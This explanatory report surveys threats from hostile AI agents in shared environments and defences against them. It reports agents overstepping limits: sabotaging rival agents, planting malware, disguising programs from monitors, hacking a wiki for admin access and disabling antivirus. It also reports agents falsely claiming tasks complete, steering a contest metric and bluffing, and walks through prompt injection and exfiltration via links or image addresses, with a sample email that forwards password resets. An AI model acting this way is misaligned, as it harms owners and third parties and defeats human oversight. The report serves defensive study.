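# Hostile AI agents in shared environments: threat models and defences

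## AI agents, their owners and the places where they meet

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions with tools, over several steps, towards a goal that someone has set for it. Companies and private people now use agents to answer mail, write software, book travel and buy things. Agents that work for different people meet when they exchange messages, post on the same platforms, trade, or read the same web pages. Most do ordinary work, but some act to harm other agents or people, because someone built them to or because an attacker has taken them over. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats the study of these dangers as a field of its own, with research still divided among computer security, game theory and distributed systems.

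### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it cannot remember anything from one call to the next or send an email. The software around it adds memory and the ability to act. OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can run on their own computers, is a good example because its parts are mostly plain text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail, describes those parts in detail.

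The agent's instructions are in a few files that cover its persona, working rules, tools and user. The software pastes these files into the model's input on every turn. Memory is also stored in files, one for lasting facts and a log for each day, which the agent can search with a tool. Tools are commands, such as running a program, opening a web page or sending a message, that the software carries out when the model outputs a request for them. The software adds each result to the input and runs the model again, until the output contains no further request. The agent can edit all of its files, including its working rules, and a sentence added to those rules is still in the input days later.

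Agents can act without their owners watching. By default, OpenClaw starts a turn every 30 minutes (a "heartbeat") in which the model goes through a checklist, and the owner sees nothing unless something needs attention. Owners can also schedule jobs for fixed times. In February 2026, however, Shapira and colleagues found that people started most of the actions in their trial, that scheduled jobs often failed to run, and that the agents usually came back for detailed instructions. Bugs may partly explain these results. Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September, keeps working after its user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

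### Owners, providers and outsiders

*Agents of Chaos* uses three roles that help show who may tell an agent what to do. The owner sets the agent up, controls the environment it runs in, and can change or withdraw its permissions. The provider supplies the language model. Anyone else who deals with the agent, such as a colleague, a shop, a stranger, or another agent, is a "non-owner", or outsider.

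The provider shapes the agent's behaviour through training, and the owner shapes it through instruction files and permissions. An outsider has no such authority but can still send the agent text and sign it with the owner's name. Shapira and colleagues therefore warn against confusing a displayed identity with a verified one.

How much control an owner has depends on the product. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home controls the machine and picks the model. A Muse user chooses which apps the agent can access and can revoke access to any of them, while Meta supplies the model and runs the virtual machine that holds the agent and the user's data. The Muse user is still the owner in the sense that the agent works for them and they can stop it, but they have to trust the provider with much more.

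### Closed teams and open ecosystems

Many multi-agent systems include no outside agents. Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant called Buzz that answers questions about a company's cloud inventory, support desk and call transcripts. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Neriya Schifter, 2026) describes Buzz as a fleet of agents. This is a closed team, in which one owner runs every agent and can inspect, correct or stop any of them.

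An open ecosystem is a shared setting that agents from many owners can enter and no single owner controls. Schroeder de Witt makes much the same distinction between closed systems whose agents cooperate and open ones whose agents may have competing objectives. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, adds a middle tier in which several organisations let their agents into a common environment under agreed rules. International air traffic works like this, with two national regulators accepting one framework.

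The tiers matter because they determine who can intervene when something goes wrong. In a closed team, the usual worry is accidental failure, such as one agent misreading another or an error spreading between agents. When the agents belong to different organisations, they may also serve opposed interests. In open environments, an owner may not know who runs the agent theirs is dealing with, and no single organisation's controls cover all the agents involved.

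### Four meeting places

The simplest way for two agents to meet is by direct message. Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google released in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, defines how agents from different makers can do this. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the steps. A company publishes an "agent card", a small file at a fixed address on its web domain, with the agent's name, a description and a list of skills in ordinary language. A client agent with a task to delegate fetches the card and adds its text to the input of its model, which uses it to pick an agent without any person reviewing the card. The client then sends the chosen agent the task and receives the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), by contrast, connects an agent to tools and data (Linux Foundation, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands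 in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to join, so that an assistant can start a message or a call there, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

Interaction is looser on social platforms, where any agent that opens a thread reads what other agents have posted there. The best-known example is Moltbook, a site only for AI agents. Meta moved to buy it in March 2026, according to AP's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026).

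In markets, the two sides have opposed interests from the start. A shopping agent looks for a low price for the buyer, while the merchant's agent works for the seller. Google and PayPal are extending A2A so that two such agents can handle product search, pricing and delivery together. A companion standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, covers payment authorisation.

Agents can also meet without addressing each other. A coding agent that works through the bug reports in a public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, reads whatever anyone has filed there, and another agent may have written some of it. An agent that reads web pages may also encounter text written by other agents. In either case, the agents' owners may never learn of each other. Schroeder de Witt counts this as interaction too, since one agent changes an environment in which another acts.

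### Prompt injection

In all of these places, text by strangers ends up in a model's input, next to the owner's instructions. Language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from a stranger's. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software joins everything into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). If an owner asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a line saying that the user also wants their private data sent to a certain address, there is a fair chance that the agent will send it.

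This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it was meant to treat as data. Simon Willison, a software developer, named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing output that its provider does not want. The victim of prompt injection is the agent's owner, who may only have asked for a summary. A jailbreak, in his account, mostly embarrasses the vendor, so developers who confuse the two tend to think prompt injection is not their problem.

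### A threat model for a personal assistant

A threat model describes what needs protection, from whom, what the attacker can do, where the attacker can get in, and which components the analyst assumes are trustworthy. Calling an agent "secure" means little without one, because an agent that is safe from a nosy colleague can still be vulnerable to a criminal who runs a web shop.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues give a threat model for agent cards. They trust the client agent and the machine it runs on but distrust every card, even one from an apparently legitimate company. Their attacker either registers a domain and publishes a deceptive card from the start, or breaks into a real company's domain and swaps the card there. Either way, the attacker controls all the free text in the card and needs no earlier contact with the agent it advertises. They also list the consequences, such as a client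 handing a sensitive task to an agent the attacker controls.

For a personal assistant that reads email, keeps a calendar and can pay, the same exercise might come out like this:

| Part | Question | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What needs protection? | The owner's mail, including password-reset messages; the calendar, which shows where the owner will be and with whom; money; the power to write and agree to things in the owner's name |
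| Attacker | Who might do harm, and why? | Any outsider, person or agent, who wants the owner's data or money, or wants to reach someone else under the owner's name |
| Abilities | What can the attacker do? | Send emails and invitations, publish web pages, run a shop with its own agent; but not log in to the owner's accounts or alter the model |
| Entry points | Where does the attacker's text reach the agent? | Incoming mail, calendar invitations, product pages, cards and messages from other agents |
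| Trusted components | What does the analysis assume to work? | The owner, the provider, the machine, the payment service, the screen on which the owner approves an action |

The last row deserves the most suspicion. Muse, a real product of roughly this kind, connects to email, calendars, payments and other services, according to ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them, and pays with a single-use card number. It asks the owner before it sends an email or buys something, and a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve everything it sends to the internet. Each measure limits the damage the main agent can do but adds something else that has to work. For example, the Sentinel must recognise a bad message, and the owner must read what they approve. ChannelNews, citing Reuters, adds that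 Meta delayed the launch after employees encountered security vulnerabilities and ways around the safeguards, and that the company accepts that Muse can still make mistakes.

The language model itself fits none of the rows well. An owner may reasonably trust that the provider built it in good faith, but nobody can yet rely on it to distinguish the owner's words from a stranger's.

Mail appears in the table as both an asset and an entry point, and it is also a way out because the assistant can send it. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The theft fails if any one of these is missing. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only its owner's notes, an attacker cannot get instructions to it. If it cannot send anything out, it may follow a malicious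 instruction, but the data stay where they are. When all three are present, a single email can be enough, such as a friendly note claiming that the owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted.

An agent can leak data through channels that are easy to overlook. It can put stolen text into the address of an image it loads from the web, or into a link for its owner to click. When researchers demonstrated such leaks in commercial products, the vendors usually closed the specific channel, but they cannot do that for people who combine tools from several makers on their own. In 2025, Willison was also deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways and may need only one of them to work.

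The trifecta describes data theft, but an assistant that can make payments can also lose its owner's money. A false product page could lead it to buy from the wrong seller without any private information leaking first. This attack requires only untrusted content and the ability to pay.

### How much agents of different owners actually meet

The figures from 2026 cover organisations, registrations, posts, payments and orders, but not encounters between agents of different owners, so any estimate of those encounters is an inference.

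Direct messaging between agents has wide declared support but little visible use. The Linux Foundation reported that by April 2026 more than 150 organisations backed A2A and the large cloud platforms had built it in. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains for public agent cards and found 310 valid ones. The true number is surely larger, because the probe could not detect agents in private registries, and the Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A prescribes no global registry to check against. Two companies that know each other may well connect their agents privately. But production use of A2A does not by itself show that agents with different owners are meeting, since a company such as Eon can use it between its own agents.

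Registration counts overstate how many AI agents can be contacted. By 13 May 2026, owners had entered more than 170,000 agents in ERC-8004, a public register on blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three blockchains and found that only 3%, 4% and 15% of the agents registered on them had a valid file with at least one live service address. That leaves roughly 12,000 agents that a stranger could have contacted. Payments are better evidence of traffic. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports 11.64 million payments in 30 days, mostly of low value, on a single network through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service within the request. But a payment record does not show whether a language model chose to buy, or whether the buyer and seller had different owners.

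AI agents meet on Moltbook, a social media site built for them. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, a small part of the 2.6 million that had registered in the site's first weeks. The security company Wiz traced 1.5 million accounts to some 17,000 human owners, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*.

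The 2026 holiday season was the first in which personal agents that could complete a purchase were widely available to consumers, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Few consumers have used them to buy anything. In a Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, 31% had tried a personal agent, but only 19% of those, or about 6% of all respondents, had used it at the payment stage, as the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Salesforce* (2026). A Salesforce executive said that about 8% of shoppers have let an agent buy for them, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*.

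Sellers have agents too. In the same survey, 39% had used a brand's own shopping agent, and Salesforce expected one brand in three to have one on its website by the big sales week in November. Buyers and sellers can therefore both use agents, but these figures don't measure how often those agents deal with each other, and some retailers prevent it. Amazon, for example, blocks agents like Muse. Shopify merchants received 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as a year earlier, according to the German trade site etailment in *KI-Shopping* (2026), though automated shopping agents still placed far fewer orders than people did.

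## What makes an agent hostile

An agent is hostile if its actions are meant to harm another agent, its owner or a third party, whether it was designed that way or taken over later. Agents can also do serious harm without being hostile, and the remedy is then usually different. The damage can look the same in both cases. For example, a flood of requests may come from a criminal's tool or from an ordinary assistant that keeps retrying.

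### Five kinds of harmful agent

An agent is hostile by design when its owner set it up to do harm, for example to run a fake shop that collects card numbers. The agent works as intended, and if a defence stops it, its owner has good reason to change it and try again.

A hijacked agent has a legitimate owner but acts for an attacker, who has taken control of it through prompt injection or a break-in. *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for attacks on multi-agent systems, simulates this by adding malicious text to one agent's standing instructions and leaving the other agents unchanged. A hijacked agent is dangerous because it keeps its accounts, its permissions and whatever trust it has earned.

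Some hijacks happen before the owner starts the agent. Someone may have trained a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) into the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists backdoors separately from attacks through the data a model reads. In both cases, the owner is honest but the agent obeys someone else.

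A self-interested agent pursues its owner's gain and harms others only when that helps its owner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interactions between AI agents, gives the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Neither the user nor the assistant intends to harm the restaurants, and a cancellation fee would probably end the practice.

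A faulty agent does harm because it is wrong about something, such as a fact, the state of its own work, or what it is allowed to do. In several cases during the two-week OpenClaw trial, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). An owner who relies on such a report is no better off than if the agent had lied. *MAS-Shield* (2025), which proposes a defence for teams of agents, distinguishes faults such as hallucinations and reasoning errors, which arise in the model, from hijacks, which need an attacker.

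Finally, agents can conflict because their owners gave them incompatible instructions. Each request is reasonable and each agent follows its instructions, but the agents cannot all succeed.

A self-interested agent and an agent that is hostile by design may both pursue their owner's gain, but the hostile agent's task requires a victim. An agent whose job is to steal card numbers, for example, cannot do that job without harming someone. A shopping agent can get a good price without cheating anyone, and if it cheats, it does so because cheating happens to help.

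### Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants

Researchers in distributed systems met a simpler version of this problem two decades ago. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, wanted to build a backup service whose members store copies of each other's files, with nobody in charge. They had three communities in mind: 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations. Every computer in the service (a "node") should follow an agreed protocol, but each belongs to someone who could alter its software. They sorted the nodes into three classes:

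- Altruistic nodes follow the protocol exactly, even when breaking it would pay.
- Rational nodes maximise their own benefit according to a known utility function, which weighs gains such as storage space against costs such as bandwidth or the threat of a fine. They depart from the protocol if and only if that raises their net benefit, so in a tie they comply.
- Byzantine nodes may depart from the protocol in any way and for any reason. They may be broken, misconfigured or taken over, or they may pursue some unknown aim, including harm for its own sake.

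The older theory classed nodes as either correct or faulty, with any departure from the protocol counted as a fault, and could guarantee results only while faults stayed below a fixed limit. Aiyer and colleagues saw that no such limit is credible when every member can gain by cheating. In theories that considered only selfish members, a single broken node could disrupt the whole service. The design by Aiyer and colleagues therefore tolerates a minority of Byzantine nodes and gives all the others an incentive to follow the protocol. A node that fails to send an expected message loses service from its neighbours, and one that answers late has to do extra work, called "penance". Their prototype could back up 100 MB to ten nodes in under four minutes and still recover the data if three of them failed.

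The five kinds of harmful agent fit this scheme unevenly:

| Kind of agent | Source of the harm | What would stop it | Class in the 2005 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile by design | Its owner's purpose | Shutting it out, or stopping its owner | Byzantine |
| Hijacked | An attacker's instructions | Removing the attacker's text or access | Byzantine |
| Self-interested | Gain for its owner | Making the harm cost more than it brings in | Rational |
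| Faulty | An error in the model or its software | Correction or repair | Byzantine |
| Drawn into conflict | Incompatible instructions | Reconciling the instructions | None fits well |

Three of the five fall in the Byzantine class, a deliberate grouping because the backup service has to survive both broken disks and saboteurs. The last row fits the scheme less well, because altruism here means obeying one protocol that all the nodes share. Language-model agents in an open ecosystem mostly have no such protocol. They follow the separate wishes of their owners, so two perfectly obedient agents can wreck each other's work.

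The rational class also depends on the designer knowing what each participant wants. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) suggests that this assumption is shaky for language models. In its game, each agent needs pieces of information that others hold. Sending a piece neither benefits nor harms the sender, and every agent has instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Some of the eight models tested withheld useful information anyway. An altruistic node would have sent it, and so would a rational one, because the scheme has rational nodes comply in a tie. The only remaining class is "Byzantine", which is correct by definition but gives a designer almost no indication of what to change.

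An agent can also change class in the middle of a conversation. A single poisoned web page can turn a loyal assistant into an attacker's tool, and the assistant may be loyal again once that text is no longer in its input. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises the classical theory for assuming a fixed, known number of Byzantine participants, when the share of compromised agents in a real deployment can grow as an infection spreads. According to the survey, the theory also assumes deterministic behaviour. If correct copies of a program always give the same output for the same input, a differing output reveals a fault. But two honest language models may well answer the same question differently, so disagreement between them is only weak evidence of a fault.

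Aiyer and colleagues relied on a trusted authority to decide who could join, with one cryptographic identity per member. A university can do that for a dormitory, but an open ecosystem has no such authority. The researchers also classified colluding nodes as Byzantine, which fits markets poorly because two sellers' agents that fix prices are acting rationally.

The meaning of "Byzantine" varies in recent work. *TAMAS* uses it only for an agent that disrupts a group with contradictory or nonsensical output, without trying to persuade. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both faulty and adversarial agents.

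### Three agents and one backend

The best evidence on conflict between obedient agents comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The paper describes an experiment based on something Anthropic had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each ran on a separate virtual machine, and a fourth machine held the backend (the server side) of an application, written in Python. One agent had to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model it tested.

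All of the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and turned to sabotage while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts on the shared machine and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down a rival's running programs. They planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work, and Anthropic describes some of what they deployed as self-replicating malware. The agents' written reasoning shows that some of this was deliberate. A copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript one, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Mythos Preview considered taking away the others' administrator rights, noted that this could harm "real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless war that would leave the backend unusable.

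Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out, and by passivity when all but one gave up. A truce required all three agents to agree to stand down or settle the matter another way. The remaining episodes were still unsettled when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In episodes that ended in a truce, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They removed their malicious code, left notes explaining the clash, and asked for a human to step in. Some apologised, including a copy of Opus 4.8 that had disguised a background program and wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon".

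However, the 98% describes only how episodes ended, and a truce could come after considerable damage. Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. In Anthropic's reading, greater capability let models take forceful action sooner but did not make them more cooperative.

Some of the truces would also have surprised the owners. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages and let the winner keep the backend. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then conceded gracefully and dropped their assigned tasks. The deal ended the fight, but no person had approved it, and two of the three instructions went unfulfilled.

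It is uncertain how far these results apply to open ecosystems. All the agents were Claude models, and those in the same episode were copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, so a truce between agents from rival companies could be harder to reach. Anthropic also designed the conflict so that at most one agent could succeed, and gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. Agents on a social platform or in a market would normally lack that control. The experiment shows that conflicting instructions are enough to produce sabotage without an attacker, but it doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur.

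For a time, these agents did try to harm each other, and an administrator who caught one killing a rival's programs would have been right to stop it. But nobody had built them to do harm or hijacked them. They harmed each other as a means to a legitimate task, and in many episodes they stopped once they understood the situation. "Drawn into conflict" describes them better than "hostile", though it does not mean that the damage was mild.

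### Hard cases

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue on a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, and soon each set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An operator would find this hard to tell from a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service to make it unusable.

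The agents were trying to finish their jobs, however, not to block the queue. Each gained a little by sending requests more often than its neighbours, and together they made the queue nearly useless. This result of self-interest has long been called a tragedy of the commons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "conflict" for any outcome, among agents with partly opposed goals, that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. That includes both the flooded queue and an overfished lake. In one benchmark that the survey cites, even the most advanced of 15 language models kept a shared resource such as a fishery from collapse in only 54% of runs. A limit on requests per agent would help a lot here, and so might a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, as Anthropic suggests, but neither would do much to stop an attacker who wants the queue to fail.

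A negotiating agent that bluffs is a milder case. Suppose a buyer's agent falsely tells a seller that it has a cheaper offer elsewhere. The seller loses money if it believes this, but the agent is self-interested. It lies to get a lower price, and would have no reason to lie to a seller who had already offered one. The agent's owner may not have asked for the lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents played a competitive game in which they managed shared resources, attacked one another and made public declarations. Deception appeared even among agents that had no explicit permission to lie, so owners can't assume that an agent won't bluff just because they never told it to.

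An agent that breaks into a system to finish a routine job is harder to classify. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 study by the security company Irregular, reports such cases among agents working in a simulated company. In one scenario, a lead agent asked a second agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki, but the wiki denied access. The lead agent had instructions not to accept "no" and to have obstacles worked around creatively, and it kept pressing. Although nobody had mentioned hacking to either agent, the second agent eventually found a weakness in the wiki's software, gave itself administrator access and retrieved the document.

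Irregular describes the whole study as involving no adversarial prompting. That is true of the wiki scenario but needs qualifying for the other two. In one, an attacker asked a backup agent to download a file that was malware, and the agent switched off the server's antivirus software to complete the download. In the other, a malicious user wanted login details published in a social media post, and two agents sometimes found ways to get them past the filter that should have blocked them. Neither requester told the agents to defeat the security software, which is Irregular's point, but both meant harm. The agents were also likely to refuse in the antivirus scenario and did refuse in most runs of the other, though the report gives no exact rates. The findings show that such behaviour can happen with ordinary tools and pushy instructions, but they are little guide to how common it is.

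The agent in the wiki case was not hostile by design, and no attacker had hijacked it. Its owner gained nothing from having the access rules broken, so "self-interested" is a poor description too. "Faulty" comes closest, if the word covers errors of judgement about what an agent may do. NIST has a similar category for uncompromised models that still threaten security because they satisfy the letter of a task or pursue the wrong objective. But most faults are aimless, and this agent took several competent steps, each chosen to get past a barrier. Irregular goes further and calls such an agent a "threat actor", the security trade's term for an attacker. That seems right as advice on what to guard against, but it suggests that the agent had a purpose beyond finishing the job, and the study has no evidence of one.

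At the other end of the range is the honest agent that repeats a lie, which does everything its owner wants and still spreads damage. Anthropic tested how easily agents are deceived. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, accuracy held near 85% for Mythos 5 and fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. If a deceived agent had passed its conclusions on to other agents, it would have unknowingly spread the lies.

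An agent that has been lied to is faulty at most, and the hostile party is whoever told the lie. Unlike an agent hijacked by prompt injection, which follows a new instruction, it still serves its owner but acts on a false premise. This difference matters for defence because a filter that looks for smuggled instructions would miss a false report about a road.

### Should defenders care about intent?

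There is a good argument that an agent's aims should not determine whether it counts as hostile. A defender can see an agent's messages and actions but not its aims. In Lee and colleagues' definitions, a faulty agent follows the protocol but makes mistakes, an adversarial agent ignores the protocol, and the other agents cannot tell which is which. Stated intentions don't help, because a hostile agent can lie about them, and in Anthropic's experiment agents disguised their programs as a rival's. Intent also doesn't change the damage, since a queue with 2.4 million requests in it is unusable whether or not anyone meant it to be.

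A defence that ignores intent can also work well. Lee and colleagues tested one with seven agents that answered questions and exchanged their answers. Four ran on a strong model, two ran on a weaker one, and the last was an adversary that claimed complete confidence in its answers. Under an earlier method, which gives more weight to agents that report more confidence, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17% when all the agents could communicate with each other. Under the new method, each agent grades the answers it receives, drops the worst of those it rates below its own, and then revises its own answer. Accuracy went from 83% to 82%. Agents can discard a wrong answer this way without determining whether it was a weak agent's honest mistake or planted by an adversary.

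This settles what to do in the first few minutes of an incident. Whoever runs the queue should block the flood first and investigate afterwards. But the method of Lee and colleagues applies to fewer cases than the argument does, because it needs questions with a right answer that the receiving agent can check for itself. A buyer's agent cannot use it to check a seller's claim about what is in the warehouse.

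More generally, preparing for the worst does not cover all the milder cases, so ignoring intent is not automatically the cautious choice. Worst-case designs lose their guarantees once too many participants misbehave, and selfish participants can easily be the majority. This was why Aiyer and colleagues separated rational nodes from Byzantine ones. A design that treats both as enemies fails when everyone is a little selfish, while one that gives participants an incentive to behave well can still work.

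Intent also determines whether an agent adapts to defences. A faulty agent does not search for gaps in a filter, and Lee and colleagues note that it may recover after a few rounds of correction. An adversary does search for gaps and may coordinate several agents to get through them, as *MAS-Shield* assumes in its threat model. Testing a defence on a large sample of past failures therefore predicts fairly well how it will handle future faults, but adversaries can invent new tactics. Aiyer and colleagues argue that passing a list of known attacks is not enough against such opponents, and that designers need a proof covering every strategy open to the attacker. Such proofs are rarely available for language models, so a defender who expects adversaries has more reason to limit what an agent can do.

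Whether talking can end a conflict depends on what the agents want. The copies of Mythos 5 could make peace because none of them wanted the others to fail. If one had been built to destroy the backend, an offer to stand down would have left it in control of the machine. Mistaking a colleague with conflicting orders for a saboteur also does harm. Anthropic's agents did this constantly and responded with sabotage, which gave the others good reason to believe the same of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* names uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make believable promises as two main causes of harmful conflict. Communication can reduce the uncertainty, but in the game with deceptive agents it changed the form of the conflict rather than simply reducing it.

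Intent also matters for blame, which the law will eventually have to turn into liability. In the backup service, a node might sign a promise to store a file and later sign a reply containing the wrong data. The two signatures prove misbehaviour, so the other members can punish the node without knowing why it misbehaved. This works if owners control their machines. If an attacker has hijacked an agent, the attacker's message carries the agent's genuine signature, and punishing the owner may mean punishing a victim. If the agent is hostile by design, the owner is the right target. After a fight like the one over the backend, it makes sense to talk to the people who gave the three agents incompatible orders.

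Defenders can infer an agent's intent from its behaviour, as courts do with people. For a defender's purposes, an agent has an aim if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about the same result. This definition does not depend on whether the agent has an inner life, and a defender can test whether an agent meets it. If charging a fee stops the harm, the agent was probably self-interested. If the harm stops when someone points out that two instructions clash, the agent was probably not hostile. If the agent changes its methods every time a defence changes, always to the same harmful end, it is fairly clearly hostile. These tests take time, and a patient adversary can behave well while they last, so they can support a judgement but not guarantee it.

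Owners have the advantage over outsiders of being able to read an agent's reasoning. Anthropic knew from the Rust agent's reasoning that it was steering the contest, and that it had warned itself not to look like it was "metric shopping". The agents on the other side saw only its proposal for what looked like a fair test.

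## How threat modelling changes when some agents are hostile

Anyone analysing an agent's security has to make assumptions about the other agents, because the aims of strangers' agents are hidden. In a closed team, it is reasonable to assume that the other agents make occasional honest mistakes. If some of them may be hostile, several convenient assumptions no longer hold.

### A vote among five agents

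Suppose five agents answer a yes/no question and the majority decides. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three agents err on the same question:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9% of cases, so voting cuts the error rate of a single agent by more than a factor of ten.

Now suppose an attacker owns two of the five agents, knows the right answer, and always has both give the wrong one. A mistake by any of the other three then makes the majority wrong. Those three all answer correctly in 0.9³ = 72.9% of cases, so the majority is wrong in the other 27.1%, compared with 10% for one honest agent. If the attacker owns three, the majority is always wrong.

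Most of this damage comes from hostility rather than poor quality. If the two bad agents tossed coins, the majority would be wrong in 8.2% of cases, because a coin is sometimes right by accident. Reliability analysis measures how often things go wrong on average, whereas security analysis looks for the worst result that an opponent with given resources can cause, which can't be read from a measured error rate. For example, an attacker's agent could answer 99 harmless questions honestly and lie only on the one that authorises a payment, and its measured accuracy would be 99%.

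### Errors that coincide

The 0.9% figure also depended on the agents erring independently. If all five always erred on the same questions, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time and voting would achieve nothing. If half of each agent's errors come from a cause that affects all five, the majority is wrong in about 5% of cases, and adding more voters hardly helps.

Experiments by Anthropic suggest that agents built on the same model are far from independent, even without an attacker. In one, 30 agents started together on building a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents were given no subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to make something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray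 tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

A shared branch name is harmless, and agents that make the same choice aren't necessarily making the same mistake. The last example is the closest to the worry about voting. Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and often run on different models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would.

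Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that if text in a company's shared code repository makes one agent misbehave, it may do the same to every similar agent that reads it. He recommends always using a different model to monitor an agent, ideally one from a different family, because otherwise whatever fools the agent may also fool its monitor.

Hostile agents can also coordinate their errors. Security analysts usually assume the worst case, in which one powerful adversary controls all the compromised machines, and Schroeder de Witt suggests a similar assumption for agents. Coordination makes little difference on a yes/no question, since there is only one wrong answer. With ten possible answers, honest mistakes would tend to scatter, while colluding agents could all choose the same wrong answer and win with fewer votes.

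### Opponents who adapt, join and send messages

Attackers, unlike faulty agents, adapt to defences. Security games, a branch of game theory, model this adaptation. The defender commits to the randomised plan that does best when the attacker responds optimally to it. Randomising helps because an attacker can learn a fixed routine and work around it. Schroeder de Witt recounts that Los Angeles International Airport used such a model. The classical version assumes a perfectly rational attacker, which is cautious but not always realistic.

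Adapting to a defence can also weaken an attack. Schroeder de Witt cites work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a market. They found that a spoofer could evade a detector that kept improving, but only by becoming less effective. A defence may therefore be worth having even if an attacker can evade it.

The vote also assumed that somebody had fixed the number of voters at five. In an open ecosystem, an attacker with two agents may be able to register many more under false identities (a Sybil attack), and agents can create other agents during a task. In *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a review of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim that a system tolerates a certain fraction of malicious members is incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member and how new agents inherit trust. There is almost no test evidence on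 changing membership. Of the 44 evaluation works they audited, 42 kept membership fixed, and the other two allowed limited creation of new agents under one administrator.

Finally, messages in a benign team may be mistaken, but a hostile agent's messages may also contain instructions, or hide a message to an accomplice in the choice of words. Even true messages can do harm. Yang and colleagues cite work in which individually truthful reports lead a group to a false conclusion, and a filter that checks each statement for accuracy would let all of those reports through.

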